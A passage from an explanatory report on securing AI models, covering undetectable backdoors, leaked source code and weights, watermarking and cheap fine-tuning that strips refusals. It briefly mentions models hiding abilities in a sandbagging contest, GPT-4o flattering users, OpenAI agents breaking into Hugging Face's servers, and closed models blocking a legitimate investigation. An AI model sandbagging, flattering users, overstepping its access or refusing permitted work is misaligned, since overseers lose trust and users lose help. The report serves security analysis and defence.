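Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain simple models, a clever enough attacker can defeat all of these methods. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

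Formally, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The attacker's algorithm produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

is negligibly small. In other words, the test does practically no better than guessing.

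Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the inspector sees only outputs. The attacker adds a backdoor that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, an inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, an inspector who has the weights might notice the signature check.

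The second result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data as well, but only for particular kinds of model. One of them uses random Fourier features, an older technique that turns an input x into many numbers of the form

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random. Training then finds a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the answer is the sign of Σwᵢφᵢ(x). The attacker follows this procedure honestly except when drawing the random gᵢ. The attacker picks a secret s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, apart from full turns and a small error. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, and so does the answer.

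The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know s. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is conjectured to be hard (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Its white-box part covers two simple kinds of classifier, in which the attacker can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick. Attackers who plant backdoors in language models have mostly used poisoned training examples. The paper suggests that this approach probably leaves detectable traces, as the backdoors caught by Microsoft's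 scanner did.

If the conjectures hold, the theorem rules out an efficient test that can clear every model of every backdoor. An inspector who finds nothing has learned only that the model passed those particular tests. Fine-tuning the model as a precaution may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

### No way to rebuild a model

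Engineers at Banbury could at least try to compile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the released binary. Nobody can practically do the same for a large model's weights.

The inspector would need all the training data, in the original order, along with every program and setting from each stage of training. Much of that data is a trade secret, and some of it may belong to other people. The inspector would also need to repeat the largest computation the developer has paid for.

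Even then, the numbers would probably not match. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) comes out as 1. Training splits each sum across thousands of processors, which may not add the parts in the same order every time. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences grow. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and they would have to do it from the start on identical hardware and software.

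A short fine-tuning run is much easier to repeat than a full training run. A developer that kept full records could let an inspector repeat this last stage from an earlier set of weights, though the inspector would still have to trust the earlier set.

Alternatively, the developer could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training program correctly, and the inspector could check the proof without repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The inspector would also have to make sure that the starting random numbers were really random, because the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed is hidden in those numbers. Even a perfect rebuild would reproduce any backdoor planted in the training data, much as Thompson's compiler reproduced its own.

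A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters a single weight. If a testing body publishes the hash of the file it examined, a customer can confirm in minutes that it has received the same file. But a matching hash only identifies the file and can't show whether the model has a backdoor. Quantising the model also changes its hash, so the testers need to examine the version that the customer will run.

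### How little is "little"?

Inspecting a model's weights can reveal more than studying its outputs alone. Someone with the weights can use prompts that a chat service may block, restore a hidden ability with one training example, or search for a trigger without knowing what it is. But none of the experiments produced the kind of finding that was routine at Banbury, where reviewers could name the line of code that disabled a safety check, explain why it was wrong and tell Huawei to rewrite it. An inspector of weights usually ends up with a suspicion, or a phrase that makes the model misbehave. The remedy is more training, which may not remove the cause.

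Some of this gap will probably close. In 2024 a widely discussed defence against backdoors needed examples of the bad behaviour to learn from, and the 2026 methods do not. Researchers still have to show that these newer methods work on models as large as those companies sell, against attackers who know about the methods.

The better methods also require the developer to grant more access. An official can look for flaws in Windows through a read-only portal, but an inspector of weights has to run the model with unrestricted inputs, record its activations and, for the most effective test of hidden ability, retrain it. A developer would want to deny a customer or a thief the same access. To keep control of that access while having its model inspected, the developer will have to bring the inspectors to its own machines, or run their tests for them and ask customers to trust the results.

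## Leaked source code: F5 in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

The reviewers at Banbury reported the flaws they found in Huawei's source code so that somebody would fix them, whereas a thief would look for flaws to exploit. Two recent leaks show what a vendor can still do after outsiders get its code. Intruders stole part of the source code for network equipment made by the American company F5, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

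### The theft from F5

F5's main product, BIG-IP, is a family of devices and programs that sit between the internet and an organisation's servers. They spread incoming traffic across the servers, screen out attacks and control who may log in. F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An attacker who controls a BIG-IP device may be able to watch the traffic, or use passwords stored on it to get further into the network.

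F5 discovered the break-in on 9 August 2025 and told investors on 15 October in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The US Justice Department had decided on 12 September that F5 should delay the announcement. The intruders had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where engineers developed BIG-IP and kept their technical notes. They copied parts of the source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed or finished fixing. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

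Estimates of how long the intruders were inside F5's network come from unnamed people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) first reported at least 12 months. Insurance Journal later dated the break-in to late 2023, more than a year and a half before F5 noticed it. The intruders reportedly got in through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against their own advice to customers, and then did almost nothing for over a year. Intruders commonly wait like this until a company deletes its old activity logs. Insurance Journal also attributed the break-in to hackers backed by the Chinese state, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless.

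F5 found no evidence that the intruders had altered its source code or the systems that build its products. The security firms NCC Group and IOActive reviewed this conclusion and supported it. If the intruders had altered either, F5 might have delivered a backdoor to its own customers, as the xz project nearly did.

### Patches, new keys and a deadline

F5 published fixes on the day it announced the theft. Its security notice covered 44 vulnerabilities rated medium to high, according to the security company Triskele Labs (2025). F5's head of security wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the updates fixed the high-severity flaws described in the stolen files. Customers downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week.

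F5 also replaced the cryptographic keys that prove an update is genuine. These work in three steps:

1. F5 computes a hash of each release and signs it with a private key that only F5 should have.
2. The customer's device checks the signature with a matching public key, which it already holds.
3. If the check fails, the device can refuse to install the release.

A thief with F5's private signing key could sign a malicious update, and F5 devices would accept it as genuine. F5 may have replaced its signing keys as a precaution, since its filing does not list them among the stolen material. It announced the replacement on 13 October, two days before disclosing the theft, according to a researcher quoted in The Stack.

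The new keys made patching harder for some customers. Devices running older software did not recognise the new signatures, and those using a strict signature check would reject the new release until an administrator took extra steps, according to F5's *New Features in BIG-IP Version 17.5.1.3*. F5's *Bug ID 2130349* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which an updated host system rejected BIG-IP software released before the change. F5 treated this as a fault and fixed it, presumably because customers still needed the older software. But changing keys protects a device only once it stops trusting the old key, because until then it would also accept a malicious update that a thief had signed with that key.

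The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued an emergency directive on 15 October. The security team of France's research network circulated the full text in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025). CISA warned that the intruders could study the source code, both as text and as a running program, to find flaws that nobody else knew about and write attacks for them. It set these deadlines:

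| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Update the main BIG-IP software and some related F5 products |
| 29 October 2025 | Send CISA a summary of the F5 products on their networks |
| 31 October 2025 | Update their remaining F5 devices and tighten the settings |
| 3 December 2025 | Send CISA a detailed inventory |
| Within a week of each release | Install every later F5 update |

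Agencies also had to find any device whose administration page was reachable from the internet, and disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported. If they could not disconnect one, they had to explain why they needed it and plan its removal. The directive did not apply to the military or the intelligence agencies.

Far more devices lay outside CISA's authority. TechRadar's *F5 breach fallout* reported that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for security problems, had found over 266,000 BIG-IP devices exposed online. *F5 breach exposes 262,000 BIG-IP systems worldwide* (Paganini, 2025) gave a later count of 262,269, with over 130,000 in the United States. These figures include an unknown number of devices that their owners had already patched. That number can't be worked out from the 24,000 downloads, because an administrator can install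 one download on many devices.

### The flaw that F5 underestimated

In October 2025 NCSC UK saw no indication that the theft had led to break-ins at F5's customers. Five months later, attackers were exploiting a flaw in BIG-IP's Access Policy Manager that F5 had patched that October. F5 had believed that an attacker could use the flaw only to disrupt the device. In March 2026 it learned that an attacker could also run commands without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw.

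F5 raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, on the older of the two scales listed in NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). Administrators often use such scores to decide which patches to install first, so the lower initial score may have led some to postpone this one. The October patch worked, and customers who installed it quickly may have escaped the attacks. But F5 did not say when the attacks had begun, and some devices may have been compromised before their owners patched them. The patch would not necessarily have removed an intruder already on a device. In at least one case, the attackers had also changed the program that checks a device for tampering.

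It is unclear whether the stolen files made these attacks possible. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* states that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data", but offers no proof. Another plausible explanation is that attackers worked out the flaw from the patch, since anyone can compare the old and new binaries to see what changed. Customers who delay installing a patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

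Shadowserver (2026) counted over 17,100 internet addresses running Access Policy Manager on 31 March, and described the figure as "just a population assessment". *Attackers Exploit RCE Flaw as 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Instances Remain Exposed* (Paganini, 2026) reported a count of over 14,000 a few days later. Neither figure shows how many devices still lacked the October patch, but attackers were exploiting a five-month-old flaw, which suggests that a fair number were unpatched.

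### Claude Code's source map

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and lets Claude read and edit files and run commands there. Programmers can install it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anthropic normally publishes only a compressed and scrambled version of the code, so customers receive something like a binary.

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that programmers use to trace scrambled code back to the original. The map pointed to an archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code*. A researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the map and posted about it on X the next day. The leak contained over 512,000 lines of code (The Hacker News, 2026) in roughly 1,900 files (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the leak,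 blamed human error in packaging the release, and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

The Claude Code leak was Anthropic's second accidental disclosure within days. Fortune had just reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 files publicly available, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model, Mythos.

Readers of the code could see Claude Code's built-in tools and all the typed commands that control it. *Inside Claude Code* reports that they also found signs of two possible future features, Kairos and autoDream. Competitors could study the design of a successful product and some of Anthropic's plans for it.

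Anthropic quickly removed the package from npm and from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By then, other users had forked it, or copied it to their own accounts, more than 40,000 times. To remove such copies, a company usually has to send the site a takedown request under copyright law. American sites generally comply, because acting promptly protects them from liability for what their users upload. But a request to GitHub does not remove a copy on somebody's laptop, or on a foreign site that ignores takedown requests. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so a competitor could still build its own version of Kairos. Takedowns could not make the code secret again, though they could make it harder to find and discourage companies from openly reusing it.

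The leaked program was of little use by itself. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the program sends the request and the relevant files to a Claude model on a remote server. The model may reply with an instruction to run a test. Claude Code runs the test, sends back the result, and repeats the exchange until the work is finished. VPN Central's *Anthropic’s Claude Code source code was exposed through an npm packaging mistake* points out that the leak exposed Claude Code's source code but not Claude's weights.

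Anyone running the leaked copy with Claude therefore still needed access to the model through Anthropic or a cloud company that sells it. Anthropic could still charge for its service, apply its filters and ban accounts. A skilled programmer could connect the code to another company's model instead, but would get only that model's abilities. The leak exposed the readable source code of a well-made tool for using Claude, a tool that customers could already download in scrambled form.

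### Why a fix works without recalling the copies

An attacker who finds a flaw in leaked code can exploit it only on machines that still have it. Customers can remove the flaw from their own machines, and they have good reason to, since they are the ones the attacker would harm. The same is true of Claude Code. It runs commands on programmers' computers, so a mistake in how it asks for permission could be dangerous, and readable source code makes such mistakes easier to find. But Anthropic can correct a mistake in the next version, and users can install that version even though 40,000 copies of the old code exist.

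The reports on unpublished flaws stolen from F5 are useful for attacking a device only until its owner installs the fixes. The stolen source code stays useful for longer, because new releases reuse much of it and the thief can keep searching for flaws that F5 has missed. F5 responded by keeping NCC Group and IOActive on to review the code further and promising a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. CyberScoop reported at the time of the disclosure that the two firms had not identified any critical vulnerabilities in the source code. As at Banbury, this was useful evidence but could not establish that no critical vulnerabilities remained.

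New versions gradually make stolen code out of date, but patches cannot restore the secrecy of the trade secrets in it. F5's shares fell by more than 10% on the day after the announcement. The company reported no material effect on its operations in its October filing, but acknowledged in its annual report, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, that the incident had harmed its business. It also warned that customers might delay purchases or cancel contracts, and that losing proprietary information could weaken its position against competitors.

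Patching a leaked program also does not help when the program is itself a weapon. Mirai, whose author published its source code in 2016, took over home routers and internet-connected cameras by trying common factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Other criminals adapted the code and kept producing new versions for years. They had no use for a safer version of Mirai, just as someone misusing leaked weights has no reason to replace them with a safer model. Only the makers and owners of the routers and cameras could fix the problem, and many owners did not know their devices were taking part in attacks.

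## Leaked weights: the Mistral model published by a customer's employee

In January 2024 a language model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It turned out to belong to Mistral AI, a French developer that publishes the weights of some of its models and sells access to others. Mistral had shared the model with a few early customers, and an employee of one of them posted it there.

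### From upload to confirmation

According to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev posted the files on or about 28 January under the name "miqu-1-70b". On the same day, an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan, a loosely moderated forum. The file list in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows three quantised versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. They were in the format used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Anyone who already used llama.cpp could download one file and start asking the model questions.

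Strangers had test results within a day. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* (Nexesenex, 2024) dates the first results to 29 January and also offers smaller versions of the model for people with less memory. On 30 January another user, 152334H, published *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a copy converted back to 16 bits per weight. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in quantisation, just as writing 0.12 as 0.1200 does not recover the original 0.1234. But most fine-tuning tools expect 16-bit weights, so the model was now easy to retrain. Two hobbyists published a fine-tuned version on 31 January, according to *MiquMaid v1 70B* (Featherless, 2024).

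Some users had already guessed that the model came from Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantised". Others suspected a publicity stunt. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on X that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main part of the training in late September 2023, on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. The leaked model was therefore about four months old.

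The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model still equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early community tests. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 16-bit copy scored 75.5%, whereas OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. The leaked model therefore did not match GPT-4 in general, but it gave strangers a product close to what Mistral was selling, and they had it working about as soon as it had downloaded.

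The speed was partly luck, because Mistral had started from Llama 2 and existing software for Llama models could load the weights. A model with a secret architecture would be harder to run without the short program that goes with it. But a customer who runs the model must also have that program, so an employee who can copy the weights can probably copy the program too.

### What the watermark could do

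A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a model's developer recognise a copy. Mensch did not describe Mistral's watermarking method or say whether the company had used the watermark to identify the customer.

One possible method is to give each customer a very slightly different set of weights. The developer draws a secret pattern s, which assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of N weights, and changes every weight wᵢ to wᵢ + εsᵢ before quantising the model. The number ε is too small to affect the answers noticeably. When a copy ŵ turns up online, the developer compares it with the original:

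C = Σᵢ sᵢ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ).

If the copy came from the customer with pattern s, C is about εN. Quantisation adds a rounding error to every weight, but these errors are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. If a typical error has size σ, they add only about σ√N to C. The mark therefore exceeds the noise by a factor of ε√N/σ. With a billion marked weights, √N is about 31,600, so the pattern would be unmistakable even if ε were a thousandth of σ.

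Users in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution* wondered whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. One replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised. A mark like the one described here would survive further quantisation, though someone with copies from two customers could compare them and try to blur the differences.

Whatever method Mistral used, its watermark did not prevent anyone from copying or running the model. A developer can use a watermark to identify which customer to hold responsible for a leak, and the watermark may deter an employee who knows about it. It did not deter this employee, and the files had been public for about three days by the time Mensch confirmed the leak.

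### Mistral's response and the surviving copies

Mensch's account proposed an edit to the model's page with the comment "Might consider attribution". He did not ask for the files to be taken down. The edited page, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a large logo drawn in text characters. Many users admired the joke, and several asked Mistral to publish the original 16-bit weights. One angry participant objected that the model was stolen and unfinished, and that nobody was entitled to more of it.

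In another discussion, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for Mistral. Others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent, which leaves no central copy to delete because downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. These were only forum posts, but one person with the file could have carried out the threat in a few hours.

It is unclear why Mistral left the files alone. Some users of the leaked model believed Mistral had no choice; wolfram, for example, asserts in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* that nobody can own copyright in weights because a machine produced them. But courts had not settled that question, and Meta had sent copyright notices over its own leaked weights a year earlier. Mistral may have decided that an old model was not worth a quarrel with the hobbyists who promoted its other models.

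152334H, the user who made the 16-bit copy, soon found that a publisher has little control over what others do with the weights. 152334H added a licence forbidding others to merge the weights with those of another model. Merging combines two models by arithmetic, for example by averaging their weights, and needs no further training. A participant in the discussion *Performance* quoted 152334H as admitting that the new licence could not stop people from merging copies they already had. By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 50 merges and 25 fine-tuned models descended from the 16-bit copy.

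One of wolfram's versions used only the leaked model, stacking its layers 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80 to make a larger model with 120 layers. Another mixed the leaked weights with a different model, and a user reported that the mixture refused fewer requests.

A user's list called *llms* shows that the original upload was still on Hugging Face in April 2025, with 712 downloads. The site's counter covers roughly the past month. In October 2025, a collection by the user synergy-float showed about 8,940 downloads for Midnight-Miqu, a popular descendant. The enlarged version by wolfram was still available in August 2026, but had only 28 downloads in a month. None of these figures include copies on private computers.

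### Meta's LLaMA leak a year earlier

Meta announced LLaMA, its first Llama model, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that offered the files or tools for downloading them, but copies kept circulating.

The LLaMA leak also led to software that made later leaks easier to use. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop after quantising it to 4 bits per weight. The Mistral files used a format from the same project. In July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, and Mistral then trained its model from it. In the discussion about removing the Mistral model, one user wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak,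 but offered no evidence.

Neither leak seems to have required breaking into the developer's computers. Mistral named a customer's employee as the source, and the LLaMA weights probably came from one of the many people with approved access. Each developer had chosen its recipients and set conditions, but the recipients had ordinary files they could copy.

### How much hardware a stolen model needs

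A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into a computer's working memory. The memory they take up is

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The leaked 4-bit file was larger, at 41.4 gigabytes, or about 4.8 bits per weight. This kind of quantisation stores extra numbers for scaling each small group of weights and keeps some parts of the model more precise.

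The program also needs memory for the conversation. For each token it stores two lists of numbers per layer, so that it does not have to process the whole text again to produce the next token. A Llama 2 model of this size has 80 layers and 1,024 numbers in each list. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes

2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

The leaked model could handle about 32,000 tokens at once, which would add almost 11 gigabytes. People with less memory could use shorter conversations.

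They could also quantise the weights further. Nexesenex published a range of smaller versions and tested them, with these results:

| Version | Graphics memory | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | 36 GB | 88.1% | 57.2% | 4.30 |
| Smaller 3-bit | 36 GB | 88.3% | 55.9% | 4.43 |
| 2-bit | 36 GB | 86.8% | 56.2% | 4.63 |
| Under 2 bits | 16 GB | 80.6% | 46.5% | 6.25 |

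Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 4.3 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 4.3 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The first three versions are hard to tell apart on the everyday questions because, with only 1,000 questions, chance alone would shift a score by about one percentage point. The smallest version was clearly worse, but it fitted on a gaming graphics card. It dates from March 2024, so volunteers were still reducing the hardware needed to run the model about six weeks after the leak took it out of Mistral's control.

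Running the model did not even require a graphics card. A participant in the attribution discussion claimed to run short queries in under a minute on a rented server without one, for 30 dollars a month. Nobody verified this, but it is plausible. The computer has to read all the weights from memory once for each token it produces. If it reads 50 gigabytes per second, the 25.5-gigabyte file allows about two tokens per second. That is roughly a hundred in a minute, which is enough for one patient user but too slow for a busy office.

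The largest models are too big for a home computer. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, which need about 1,050 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, leaving 78 for conversations. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Quantising to 4 bits would halve the memory needed to 525 gigabytes, still far more than a home computer has. Many very large models run faster by using only some of their weights for each token, but all of the weights still have to be available.

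The need for hardware of this kind excludes most hobbyists. It would not stop a foreign government, a rival company or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone can rent data-centre processors by the hour. A company may even host a leaked model commercially. Featherless, which runs models for paying customers, still listed the 16-bit copy on its *miqu 1 70b sf* page in June 2026.

The file's size does little to prevent theft either. Copying 1,050 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two hours and twenty minutes. A developer might notice such a transfer leaving its own network, but would be less likely to notice one inside a customer's building.

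### Why a fix does not reach the thief

F5 could limit the damage from its stolen source code because its customers wanted to install the repairs. Releasing a safer model would have done little to limit the damage from Mistral's leak. Someone who uses leaked weights to write fraudulent emails would install an update only if it made the model more useful for fraud, and a safer version would make it less useful.

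The people at risk are the recipients of the emails. They do not have the model, may never have heard of the leak, and cannot delete the fraudster's copy. They can only strengthen their defences, for instance by filtering email better or confirming payments by telephone.

Some holders of a leaked or openly published model do want fixes. A company that builds a product on one inherits its flaws, such as a weakness to malicious prompts, and has good reason to switch to a better version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer still cannot ensure that users adopt an update, whereas the host of a closed model can apply it for everyone. Honest users may therefore become safer while people who misuse the model keep using the old version.

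A developer cannot remotely switch off a leaked copy of the weights. Some programs check their licence over the internet and will not start if it has lapsed. Skilled users often remove such checks, but weights cannot contain one at all, because they are only numbers and the holder chooses which program reads them. A check would have to be in that program or in the hardware, and a thief who has the bare weights can use a different program on a different machine.

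Takedowns cannot retrieve leaked weights, just as they could not retrieve Claude Code's source code, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A developer that acts within hours might limit a leak to a few people, but the threats to re-upload the Mistral model suggest that takedowns work poorly once a model has become popular.

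The closest substitute for patching leaked weights is to fix the systems they could be used to attack. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use it to find them first and tell the companies concerned. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos in April 2026, when it gave about 40 companies early access to improve their security before a wider release. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If the Mythos weights leaked, a thief could no longer exploit those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox. But this approach depends on finding the right flaws early and on users installing the fixes. It also does little against fraud, which exploits people's trust.

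### Withdrawing a hosted model

Developers have far more control when the weights stay on machines that they or their cloud partners operate. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was too eager to please, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. Users did not have to install anything, and they could not keep the faulty version even if they preferred it.

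Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If someone found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected model but could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

Mythos was a harder test of this control. A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly began using the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who drew on reporting by Bloomberg, one member was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. The group used that member's access, together with information that hackers had earlier obtained from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

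Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the model and does not claim that they took its weights, although the article's headline calls this a leak. Anthropic could still cut off their access by closing the route they had used, but it first had to find out about them. The group had reportedly used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg reported on the group. It had apparently not attempted any cyberattacks, but a malicious group could have done serious damage in that time, and withdrawing its access afterwards would not have undone the damage.

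Anthropic also suspended one of its models, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Suspending a hosted model disrupts service for paying customers, but it effectively cuts off anyone misusing the model, because no user has a copy to fall back on.

### Does a leak stop mattering after four months?

One objection is that stolen models soon go out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. If that holds, anyone will be able to legally download a model as capable as a newly released closed one about four months after its release, so a thief who steals it three months after release gains an advantage of only about one month.

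The Mistral leak followed this pattern. In April 2024, less than three months after the upload, Meta published Llama 3, including a version with 70 billion weights. Meta reported that this version scored 82% on MMLU, compared with 75.5% for the leaked model, though the two tests may have differed in their details. Hobbyists could now get a better model of the same size without using a stolen one. Even wolfram's page recommended Mistral's newer official models. Interest in the leaked model faded, though downloads of Midnight-Miqu show that some people still preferred a descendant of it more than a year and a half later.

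The lag limits the developer's commercial loss. Customers will not pay much for an old model when a free one is as good, so a rival who copies the old model gains only a short-lived advantage. The lag also limits how much a leak adds to misuse, because the stolen model makes little difference to criminals once they can download an equally capable open one.

Estimates of the gap have changed over time. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year. The four-month estimate is also for models in general, and the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be longer. Developers can filter hazardous material out of their training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. If the makers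 of open models do this and the maker of a closed model does not, the open models may match the closed one on ordinary tests but not in dangerous abilities.

A thief can also do harm with a stolen model during the lag before a comparable open model appears, and the open model's release does not bring back stolen money or files. Attackers were still breaking into BIG-IP devices through a flaw that F5 had patched five months earlier, so many organisations need more than four months to install even an existing patch. If the stolen model were unusually good at finding such flaws, the thief could use it before the owners of the vulnerable machines had caught up.

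The objection also assumes that a thief values only the model's general ability. Weights can help an attacker find prompts that get past the model's safeguards while the developer is still selling it. In this one case the developer has a useful remedy, because it can change the hosted model to make those prompts less effective. A customer's private data is harder to protect. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its internal records, the model may memorise some of them, and whoever steals the weights may be able to extract them. Those records are just as confidential after a better model comes out.

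## Fine-tuning for misuse: OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

Strangers were retraining the leaked Mistral model within three days of the upload, without knowing how Mistral had built it. Someone who wanted help with a weapon or hacking could retrain a model too. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse to try to measure how far such a person could get with it.

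### Why changing a model costs so little

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and working out how to change each weight takes about four more. Fine-tuning follows the same formula, but D is far smaller.

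According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 processor-hours. The two models need similar amounts of computation per token, because the fine-tuned model has 6.9 billion weights and gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights for any one token.

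Assuming either processor rents for $3 an hour, the original training would cost $6.3 million and the fine-tuning about $100. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b would cost more, because all of its weights have to be in memory, but even ten times as much would be only $1,000. The $6.3 million leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which someone who has the finished weights also doesn't have to pay for.

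Fine-tuning can work with so little text because the model already has most of the ability it needs. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question has usually learned the chemistry, then learned in safety training when to withhold the answer. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest, training on a single example restored an ability that a model had been hiding.

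Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, though that number probably includes many copies and variants of the same models. Some users have good reasons for wanting fewer refusals. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, closed models misidentified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked parts of it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help.

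### OpenAI attacks its own model

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the level of dangerous ability called High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and found it below High. But anyone who downloaded the weights could change them, so OpenAI also tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

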